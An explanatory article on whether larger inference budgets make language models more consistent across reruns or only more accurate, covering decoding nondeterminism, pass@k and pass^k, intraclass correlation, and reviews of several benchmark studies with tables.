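# Do larger inference budgets make language models more reliable, or only more accurate?

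## What is an inference budget, and how does reliability differ from accuracy?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Inference is the process of running a trained model to answer a request. The inference budget is the computation the model may use for one request, which developers measure in tokens, sampled answers, rounds of revision or dollars. A larger budget usually raises accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. An ordinary benchmark score can't show whether a larger budget also makes the model more reliable, meaning that it answers the same request correctly every time.

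### How a model arrives at an answer

A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

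In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-support system with four possible next steps. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 are converted into probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a clarifying question and 0.019 for denying the request. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so it looks up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws at random according to these probabilities, so it chooses a different step in more than a third of runs.

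A parameter called temperature controls how random the draw is. The decoder divides every score z by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities, so the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens. The probability of the order lookup rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

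Reasoning models write a long text, called the reasoning trace, before they give an answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to break a problem into steps, correct its own mistakes and switch approach when one fails. OpenAI hid the raw trace from users and showed them a summary. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the trace is a sequence of generated tokens like any other, and that the final answer depends on what it contains. In a trace of ten thousand tokens, two runs have ten thousand places to diverge, but a run that has gone wrong also has more room to recover. Nobody can tell from the mechanism alone which effect is larger.

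### Three ways to spend more

The simplest way to increase the inference budget is to let a single run go on longer. Providers offer this through an effort setting in the model's API (the interface through which other software calls the model), with values such as low, medium and high. The customer picks a value, and the model reasons for a shorter or longer time before answering. Providers implement this setting differently.

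A developer can also sample several answers to the same question in parallel. Under majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency, the system returns the most frequent answer. Under best-of-n, it samples n answers and returns the one a checker scores highest. The checker may be a test suite, a proof checker, a trained scoring model or the model itself.

In sequential revision, the model uses its budget to make attempts one after another, extending or correcting its earlier work each time. It may receive outside feedback, such as an error message, or have only its earlier attempt to work from.

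A product may combine all of these without the user seeing it, which makes it easy to confuse the samples inside a method with repeated runs of the method. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) insist on this distinction in *ReasonBENCH*. A system that draws 64 answers and takes a vote still delivers one result. A rerun means sending the same request to the same system again with the same settings, which here means 64 new answers and a new vote.

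### Why the same request gives different results

Sampling is the obvious cause of variation between runs. At any temperature above zero, the decoder draws tokens at random, and one different token changes the context for all the tokens after it. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so an operator can in principle replay a run exactly by fixing the generator's starting value, the seed. This works only if the token probabilities are also identical in both runs, which is often not the case on a shared server.

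Reruns can differ even at temperature zero, where no random draw takes place, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the chip's routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the difference in rounding can swap them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejected a popular alternative explanation for language models, that the parallel cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and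 so change the order of additions. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same chip, gives results identical to the last bit.

The lab measured the effect by asking an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different completions. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds on the best deterministic version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported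 cutting the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, a widely used serving program, and letting users fix a seed for each request. Engineers still wrongly assume that greedy decoding is reproducible, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026).

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes. It found that numerical variation from rounding hardly matters for tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1, but matters a lot for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model's probabilities are already split. The difference over Feynman's birthplace was harmless, but a similar difference in the middle of a proof could change which method the model uses.

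Potatmitis and colleagues found that lowering the temperature did little to make the scores of whole reasoning systems more consistent. For a selection of methods and tasks, they compared the spread of scores across repeated runs at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The spread at 0 was about as wide as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. They ran the methods on GPT-4.1 Nano, which OpenAI hosts, so they, like any customer of such a service, could not separate the effect of batching from that of anything else that changed on the provider's side.

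Agents, which are models that call tools and act on the results in a loop, vary between runs for additional reasons. Web pages change, someone edits a database row, an API times out, or the provider updates the model. Fixing the random seed prevents none of these. Small differences in wording also matter more when the text is an instruction to other software. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers with status "active" on one run and "active" or "pending" on another, so a difference of a few tokens changes which customers are returned.

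### Four measures

A question's success rate, p, is the fraction of runs on which a model answers it correctly. Accuracy is the average of p over all the questions in a test. Rerun consistency is how often reruns of one request give the same result, right or wrong, so a model that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent on that question.

The other two measures are based on groups of k runs. For a single question, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k succeed, which is p^k. To estimate them, researchers run each question n times, with n at least as large as k, and consider every possible group of k runs. They estimate pass@k as the share of groups with at least one success and pass^k as the share in which every run succeeds, then average each over the questions.

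Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) set out the standard estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each, and a closely related model from the same paper solved 77.5% when it had 100 samples per problem and unit tests selected the best one. The measure suits programming because tests can identify a working program, and Chen and colleagues noted that it amounts to letting an oracle choose the best of k samples. One of their example problems had a success rate of 0.005, which gives about a 39% chance of at least one solution in 100 runs. Another had a success rate of 0.9, but the chance of solving it five times in a row is only 59%.

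Customer service has no such oracle, so a wrong refund on the first attempt counts as a failure even if a later attempt would have been right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task correctly on all k runs. The test puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer and compares the shop's database at the end with the one correct outcome. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been 2%, and if the agent had always solved the same set of tasks and failed the rest, it would have stayed at 61%. The agent evidently solved some tasks consistently and others only some of the time.

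### Two systems that are both 80% accurate

Two hypothetical systems show the extremes. System A always solves the same 80% of questions and always fails the rest. System B has an 80% chance of solving each question on each run, independent of its other runs.

| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Chance that two runs are both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
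| System B | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

The two systems would tie on a leaderboard, but an office that used them to process tax returns would find them very different. After a trial period with System A, the staff might learn that it fails on returns with foreign income, send those to a person and leave the others to the machine. System B has no such group of returns to set aside. It may get a return wrong on Tuesday that it handled correctly on Monday, so somebody has to check all of them. The central complaint against accuracy as a measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is that it gives the same score to an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and one that fails unpredictably at the same rate.

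"Identifiable" matters as much as "fixed" there. Deterministic serving would make System B give the same answer whenever it received exactly the same request, and its pass^5 would rise to 0.80, but only because one random draw per question had been frozen. The staff could not learn a pattern in the failures, and a customer who phrased the same question differently would get a new draw. System B does have the advantage that five attempts almost always include a correct one, which an office with a trustworthy checker could use.

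Accuracy and consistency can also vary separately in real models. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question of a four-choice general-knowledge test ten times and counted the questions on which at least nine answers matched. When they raised the temperature of Qwen2.5-72B from 0.3 to 1.0, its accuracy barely changed, from 0.826 to 0.823, but the share of consistently answered questions fell from 96% to 87%. Mixtral 8x7B came close to being a System A. At a temperature of 0.7, it was consistently right on 70% of the questions and consistently wrong on 29%. These models answered without writing out any reasoning first, so the results don't show how longer reasoning affects accuracy or consistency. Pinhanez and colleagues add that in many countries a company that gives different answers to customers with identical questions may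 face legal claims for deception or discrimination.

Reliability, in the narrow sense that pass^k measures, means answering the same question correctly on every run. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly to include performing steadily when requests are reworded or tools fail, predicting when an answer is likely to be wrong, and limiting how bad a failure can be.

The case for larger inference budgets has rested on accuracy from the start. In August 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that choosing the inference method according to each mathematics problem's difficulty could beat best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation. They also found that extra inference let a small model outperform one 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time, but helped very little on the hardest problems.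 A month later, OpenAI reported o1's results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples.

Either kind of system could produce those averages. Suppose a higher effort setting raises System B's accuracy from 80% to 90%. If it now answers every question correctly nine times in ten, pass^5 rises from 0.33 to 0.59, but the user still cannot tell which answers to trust. If it instead always succeeds on nine-tenths of the questions and always fails on the rest, pass^5 is 0.90, and a user who learns to recognise the failing questions can send them to a person. Does a larger budget move a system toward that second outcome, or only raise the average?

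## How much consistency comes from higher accuracy alone?

Raising a model's success rate on a question, p, changes how often repeated runs match in correctness, even if nothing else about the model changes. Two independent runs are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)², so they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 at p = 0.1, 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.82 at p = 0.9.

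Suppose a higher effort setting raises a model's chance of answering a hard question correctly from 0.1 to 0.5. Its reruns will then agree much less often. The same setting may raise the chance on an easier question from 0.5 to 0.9, which makes reruns agree much more often. Higher accuracy alone is enough to produce both changes. As the budget grows, consistency will therefore tend to fall on a test full of hard questions and rise on an easy one.

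### Separating the two effects

Let m be the mean accuracy over a whole test, Var(p) the variance of the success rates across its questions, and E[p(1 − p)] the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. Then

m(1 − m) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

This follows because the average of p(1 − p) is m minus the average of p², and the average of p² is m² + Var(p). The left side depends only on accuracy. On the right, Var(p) measures how much p varies between questions, and E[p(1 − p)] measures how much results vary between runs of the same question.

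For both of the 80% systems described earlier, m(1 − m) is 0.16. System A's success rate on each question is either 0 or 1, so its runs never differ and the whole 0.16 is Var(p). System B's success rate is 0.8 on every question, so Var(p) is zero and all of the 0.16 is variation between runs. Error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, uses a similar split.

If p is a question's success rate, the average chance that two reruns agree on right or wrong is 1 − 2E[p(1 − p)]. At a given accuracy m, this chance is lowest when every question has the same success rate, as in System B. The minimum is 0.68 at 80% accuracy and 0.82 at 90%, so the ten-point gain in accuracy alone raises it by 0.14. Consistency improves beyond the effect of accuracy when, at equal m, questions' success rates move toward 0 and 1, making Var(p) a larger share of m(1 − m).

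Statisticians in psychology and medicine call this share the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It equals (agreement − minimum agreement) / (1 − minimum agreement), and it is 0 for System B and 1 for System A. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed reporting the ICC next to accuracy. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question of two tests. GAIA requires reasoning and tool use, and the rows below cover its 26 hardest questions. FRAMES requires combining facts from several documents. The agreement figures are calculated from the published accuracies and variances.

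| | Accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Actual agreement | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

On the GAIA questions, GPT-5's reruns agreed less often than GPT-4o's, yet its ICC was twice as high. GPT-4o's reruns agreed because nearly all of them failed. At GPT-5's accuracy, agreement could have been as low as 0.51, but it was 0.81.

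On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate and less consistent by either measure. That result comes from 50 questions, and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so some of a slower model's errors may have been timeouts. Both comparisons are also between different models rather than between inference budgets for one model.

Mustahsan and colleagues go further and argue that, when choosing a component for a larger agent system, an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if ICC improves too. This seems too strict. For example, a system that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has an ICC of 1 and a pass^5 of 0.50. A system that solves every question nine times in ten has an ICC of 0, but its pass^5 is higher, at 0.59. ICC also depends on the test. If all the questions are equally hard for an agent, its ICC will be low however rarely it fails, so comparing ICCs makes sense only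 on the same questions.

### Agreement on the answer itself

Comparing two runs only on whether each is right or wrong treats all wrong answers as the same. The chance that both runs give the same answer is p² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of each wrong answer, where p is the probability of a correct answer. If there are d equally likely wrong answers, this is p² + (1 − p)²/d.

| Success rate | Yes/no question (d = 1) | Four choices (d = 3) | Open question (d = 100) |
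|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Raising accuracy from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers agreement between runs on a yes/no question and raises it on an open one. Two analyses of the same runs could therefore show opposite effects of a larger budget if one compared right-or-wrong grades and the other compared the answers themselves.

Real errors don't spread evenly, since a model that has learned something false gives the same wrong answer each time. In the multiple-choice experiments by Pinhanez and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 8-billion-parameter IBM Granite base model had almost the same accuracy at temperature 1.0, 0.465 and 0.462. But the DeepSeek model gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on 34% of the questions, compared with 11% for the Granite model. The DeepSeek model was consistently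 wrong on about 10% of all questions, and the Granite model on roughly 1%.

A small model from the company Pathway is the extreme case. In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model reasons by repeated internal computation, without writing a reasoning trace, and may submit two candidate answers. It solved 118 of 400 tasks at its standard effort setting and 111 at its minimum setting, which cost a third as much. At each setting, reruns on all 419 test grids gave byte-identical output.

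E[p(1 − p)] was therefore zero at both settings, even though the model failed more than 70% of its tasks. Extra effort could not make the results more consistent and only changed which tasks the model solved. With more effort, it solved 13 new tasks and failed 6 it had solved before, a difference that Engdahl and colleagues regard as statistically unresolved. The repeatability also applied only to identical requests. On another puzzle set, the team changed the task labels and how requests were grouped into batches, and the model's first candidate changed on 38 of 480 inputs, although the total score stayed the same.

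### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model succeeds on c of N runs of a question. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, counting it as zero when b is larger than a. The group-counting estimates described earlier are then

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k).

If eight of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.22. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1.

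Raising the measured success rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.33 for a rate of 0.8, overstates reliability on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why. The measured rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and taking a power enlarges the errors on the high side more. If the true success rate is 0.8 and there are ten runs, this method gives 0.41 on average, while counting the groups of five runs that all succeed gives the correct 0.33.

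These measures also mix accuracy with consistency. At accuracy m, the average pass^k can range from m^k, when every task has the same success rate, to m, when every task's success rate is 0 or 1. The 2% and 61% limits for GPT-4o in *τ-bench* are the two ends of this range. Princeton University, which scores agents for consistency, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it tested, but the size of the gap depends partly on accuracy.

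Sometimes the effect of accuracy nearly cancels when two systems are compared. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% on all five. The larger Devstral-2, running in a different agent program, solved 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Their average accuracies, m, are about equally far from 50%, so m(1 − m) is nearly the same, at 0.226 and 0.232. But DeepSWE-preview had both successes and failures across five runs on 37% of tasks, compared with 27% for Devstral-2. Accuracy can't account for that difference, but the model, the agent program or both might.

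### Twenty attempts at 507 office tasks

Li, Ko and colleagues introduced a larger test of this kind, Thinkingbox, in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026). It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. An agent talks to a simulated user, looks up records and policies, and changes a database. It passes only if the database ends in the right state and it has changed nothing else. On some tasks, its last message is also checked. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

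GPT-6 Astra was fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20. Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had a pass@20 of 93.89% and a published pass^20 of 17.60%. That pass^20 comes from the shortcut formula; Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks, or 13.4%, on all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues chose the formula because counting groups gives zero for any task with even one failure in 20 runs, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

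| | pass@1 | Never passed | Mixed results | Passed all 20 | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 0.93 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 0.74 |

The last column is estimated from the published standard errors. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are almost equally accurate, and at that accuracy, agreement could be as low as 0.51 for either. Variation between runs of the same task, E[p(1 − p)], is about 0.04 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi-K3. The two models are about as close to System A and System B as two real models of equal accuracy are likely to be.

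Which model is more useful depends on whether anyone can check the work. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so a firm with a good automatic checker might prefer it. Without a checker, failures are hard to notice, because in about 81% of failed attempts across 12 models, the agent had changed the records and ended the conversation normally.

Some of the variation came from the simulated user, another language model that phrased its replies differently each time, so these attempts were not exact reruns. All models faced the same simulator, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. The models served through Microsoft's API that accept an effort setting ran at medium, so the results don't show how a larger budget would affect any one of them.

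Thinkingbox includes one comparison of the same model before and after further training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on separate tasks of the same type, and its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions task by task. The measured success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Pass@5 and pass@20 barely changed, while pass^5 and pass^20 were higher after training. They conclude that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve.

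The variance identity gives the share of this gain that came from accuracy alone. By the same estimate from standard errors, the chance that two runs agree rose from 0.73 to 0.80. If ICC had stayed the same, the higher accuracy would have raised agreement only to about 0.75, so most of the gain did not come from accuracy. The gain came from training rather than a larger inference budget, but the same calculation can be used to compare two effort settings.

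### How many runs, and how many questions?

Let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and m the average of p across questions. The variance in correctness, m(1 − m), is the sum of E[p(1 − p)], which reflects variation between runs, and Var(p), which reflects variation between questions. One run per question can't separate these two terms. Two runs are enough in principle, because the share of questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong estimates 2E[p(1 − p)].

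A stable benchmark score doesn't show that a model is consistent on each question, because changes on separate questions largely cancel. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points, although 37% of tasks in the same setup had mixed results over five runs. Single-run scores still spanned a range of 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, which is enough to obscure the small improvements that many papers report or to make them appear where there are none. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend doing a power analysis before an experiment to calculate how many runs it needs to detect a change of a given size.

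The best way to divide up the runs depends on the goal. Milletarì and Kundu describe a benchmark as a hierarchy of business scenarios, tasks within a scenario and runs of a task. For M tasks with N runs each, the sampling variance of mean accuracy is

Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN).

More runs shrink only the second term, because they add no information about tasks outside the test. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, far too small. For accuracy on a wider population of tasks, it is therefore best to run as many tasks as possible once each. (If only the tasks in the benchmark matter, the first term drops out and extra runs are just as good.)

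Measuring consistency requires running each question more than once. Suppose the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a fixed total number of runs, four or five runs per question then give the most precise estimate of how often two runs disagree. Five runs on each of 500 questions, at each of two effort settings, would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of four or five percentage points in the rate of disagreement. With 100 questions, the change would have to be about ten points. Going from ten runs per question to 20 narrows the margin of error by only about an eighth.

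Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more runs, with 8 to 16 per question on most of their tests and at least 32 on the hardest, because their ICC estimates kept falling until they reached those numbers. Much of that fall comes from their formula, which counts the noise in each question's measured success rate as a real difference between questions. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the ICC estimate was 0.648 with two runs and 0.561 with 64. If the true value is close to 0.561, this error alone would raise the two-run estimate to about 0.64. Subtracting the noise removes most of this bias, though an estimate from two runs is still imprecise.

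Estimating pass@k or pass^k takes at least k runs, and preferably more. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times k runs for pass@k, based on a calculation of the largest possible errors. Questions with very low success rates need many runs. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues reduce that number by pooling information across tasks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. Pass@k computed from few runs often gives unstable model rankings, so Hariri, Samandar and colleagues propose in *Don’t Pass@k* to replace it with an estimate of the success rate and a range of plausible values.

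Even 20 successes out of 20 don't prove that a model will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 86% on a task has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, but it would still fail about one request in seven.

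## Do higher effort settings make a model repeat its answer?

A model repeats its answer more often at a higher effort setting when the extra reasoning also makes it more accurate, and the increase is about as large as you would expect from the higher accuracy alone. On requests with no single right answer, such as which software to buy, agreement between runs hardly changes. These findings come from tests of single requests. Some of the tests had too few runs to detect a moderate change, and several compared different wordings of a question instead of exact reruns.

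### Ten runs per setting on six tasks

Potatmitis and colleagues concluded that higher effort settings neither improved answers nor reduced the variation between runs. They ran GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash ten times at each setting on ReasonBENCH, a suite they built to study that variation. Its 509 problems are divided into six tasks: number puzzles, programming, college science, expert-level exam questions, questions that combine facts from several documents, and sonnets that must include three given words. Output tokens rose steadily with effort, but differences in score between settings stayed within the run-to-run uncertainty.

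Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread in scores, so the conclusion about it needs care. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the average variance between runs of the same question, E[p(1 − p)], is 0.10. If the questions vary independently, the test score has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points from run to run. If higher effort halved the variance, the standard deviation would fall to 2.2 points. With ten runs at each setting, a standard comparison of two variances would detect that change only about 15% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the variance would have to fall about sevenfold, which would reduce the standard deviation from 3.2 points to 1.2. Pooling all six tasks for one model would make a roughly twofold change detectable at the same rate, provided that effort has the same proportional effect on every task.

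Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that nine runs are enough to show that a score with a true standard deviation of 4 points varies by more than 2.1 points, a spread large enough to obscure a five-point difference between two systems. Their calculation compares one spread with a fixed threshold, and comparing the spreads at two effort settings takes far more data.

The team also compared settings question by question, and counted a question as better or worse only if the confidence intervals from its ten runs did not overlap. This method can miss large changes too. With the common Wilson formula, the intervals for five and ten successes in ten runs overlap, so a question that improved from five successes to ten would count as unchanged.

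Setting the temperature to zero left the spread of scores about as wide as before in the suite's test of three problem-solving methods on three tasks. Two of the nine combinations had no spread to reduce, because one always scored 100% and the other always scored zero. In the other seven, random choices inside the methods may have added to the variation caused by batching on a shared server. More reasoning would not remove either source of variation. But the test used GPT-4.1 Nano, which writes no reasoning trace, so the result doesn't show whether a long trace amplifies such variation or corrects it.

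### Questions with no single right answer

A request such as "best CRM" (software for managing customer relations) has many acceptable answers, so accuracy has no clear meaning, but a user may still want the same advice twice. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) sent 50 buying questions to OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6, both with web search. They ran each question 30 times within a day at each of two effort settings, low and high, for 6,000 runs in all. They compared every pair of reruns using Jaccard similarity, the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Two lists of six brands that share four have a similarity of 4/8, or 0.50.

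| Overlap between reruns | gpt-5.4-mini, low | gpt-5.4-mini, high | claude-sonnet-4-6, low | claude-sonnet-4-6, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brands mentioned | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Brands recommended | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Websites retrieved | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Higher effort raised the overlap of recommended brands by 0.04 on the OpenAI model and lowered it by 0.02 on Claude. Jack and colleagues attribute only +0.005 and −0.015 of these changes to effort, but they don't give a formula for this "effort component".

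Another of their figures casts doubt on that breakdown. When they paired a low-effort run with a high-effort run of the same question, the recommended brands overlapped by 0.59 on gpt-5.4-mini and 0.64 on Claude. Pairs of runs at the same setting overlapped less, averaging 0.52 and 0.60 across the two settings. They should overlap at least as much, because mixing settings can add differences between runs but can't remove any. The team probably calculated the two sets of figures differently. The values in the table are safer to rely on, and they show no consistent effect of effort on recommendations.

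Some of the measured disagreement comes from the grading. Two language models extracted the brands from each answer, and a brand counted only if both found it. Their lists for the same answer had a similarity of about 0.66. This noise affected both effort settings and could hide a small improvement.

Effort had its largest effect on the web searches. At high effort, the overlap between the websites Claude retrieved on each rerun rose from 0.63 to 0.74, but its recommendations became no more repeatable. Jack and colleagues write that the setting with the most stable searches also had the most stable recommendations. However, their table shows that recommendations were slightly more stable at low effort.

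All four authors work at a company called Unusual. They argue that commercial tools for tracking how often AI assistants mention a brand measure the wrong thing. They name several of these tools but do not say what Unusual sells. Their argument would be weaker if higher effort made answers stable, so a replication by someone with no stake in the market would be valuable.

Their main finding is that cosmetic changes in wording, such as replacing "best CRM" with "top CRM", reduced the overlap of recommended brands to 0.29. The two companies' models had an overlap of 0.33 when given identical wording, though on a different set of questions. Higher effort changed the overlap between rewordings by at most 0.05 in either direction, but the team could make this comparison only on gpt-5.4-mini.

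A model can give the same answer every time a prompt is rerun and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found an extreme case. They gave models 18 dilemmas, each a choice between options A and B that no rule could settle. Each model faced each dilemma 40 times, with the two options swapped in half of the runs. On one dilemma, claude-opus-4-8 answered B in all 20 runs of each order, so its choice depended entirely on which option came second.

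That example came from a subscription command-line tool. Won and colleagues also used Anthropic's API, first with reasoning off and then with it at maximum effort. The number of dilemmas, out of 18, on which the model mostly gave the same letter in both orders fell from seven to four for claude-opus-4-8 and from five to three for claude-sonnet-5. These drops are weak evidence that reasoning reduced the letter habit, because a model with no preferences would give the same letter in both orders on about six dilemmas by chance. Reasoning also did not make the models settle more firmly on one option. The team measured this with an index that is 0 if a model picks each option half the time on every dilemma and 1 if it always picks the same option on each. The index fell from 0.66 to 0.64 for claude-opus-4-8 and from 0.79 to 0.67 for claude-sonnet-5.

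### Logic questions with one answer

Effort makes a large difference when the answer follows from facts in the question. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, told GPT-5.4 the order of each neighbouring pair in a line of people, with the statements shuffled, then asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A second version reshuffled the statements and reworded some without changing their meaning, for example from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". The main test had 200 pairs of questions at each of nine lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people.

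| People in line | Effort | Correct, original | Correct, reworded | Same answer to both | Same answer if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 | none | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| 4 to 1,024 | low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| 4 to 1,024 | medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 4 to 1,024 | high | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| 2,048 | none | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 56.0% |
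| 2,048 | low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% | 50.9% |
| 2,048 | medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% | 58.1% |
| 2,048 | high | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% | 63.2% |

The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, shows the agreement expected if errors on the two versions were independent. On lines of up to 1,024 people, agreement between the two versions rose from 79.2% without reasoning to 99.4% at high effort. Accuracy alone accounts for that rise. Agreement was 11.5 points above the independent level without reasoning, and almost exactly at that level at medium and high effort.

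Jiang and Zhai also reran the original questions unchanged at two of the settings. Agreement between runs rose from 90.3% without reasoning to 98.8% at medium effort. Given the model's accuracy at each setting, agreement could have been as low as 64.7% without reasoning and 98.8% at medium effort. The intraclass correlation, which measures where agreement lies between its minimum and 100%, therefore fell from about 0.73 to about zero. If it had stayed at 0.73, reruns at medium effort would have agreed 99.7% of the time. Higher effort made GPT-5.4 repeat its answers more often only because it made the model more accurate.

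Assuming that both runs were equally accurate, the model repeated about four in five of its wrong answers on the rerun when it answered without reasoning, and hardly any at medium effort. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was about 20% without reasoning and nearly 100% at medium effort. The medium-effort figure is very rough because it depends on about eleven wrong answers in 1,800. Still, the results suggest that on questions like these, asking twice exposes most errors at medium effort but misses most of them without reasoning.

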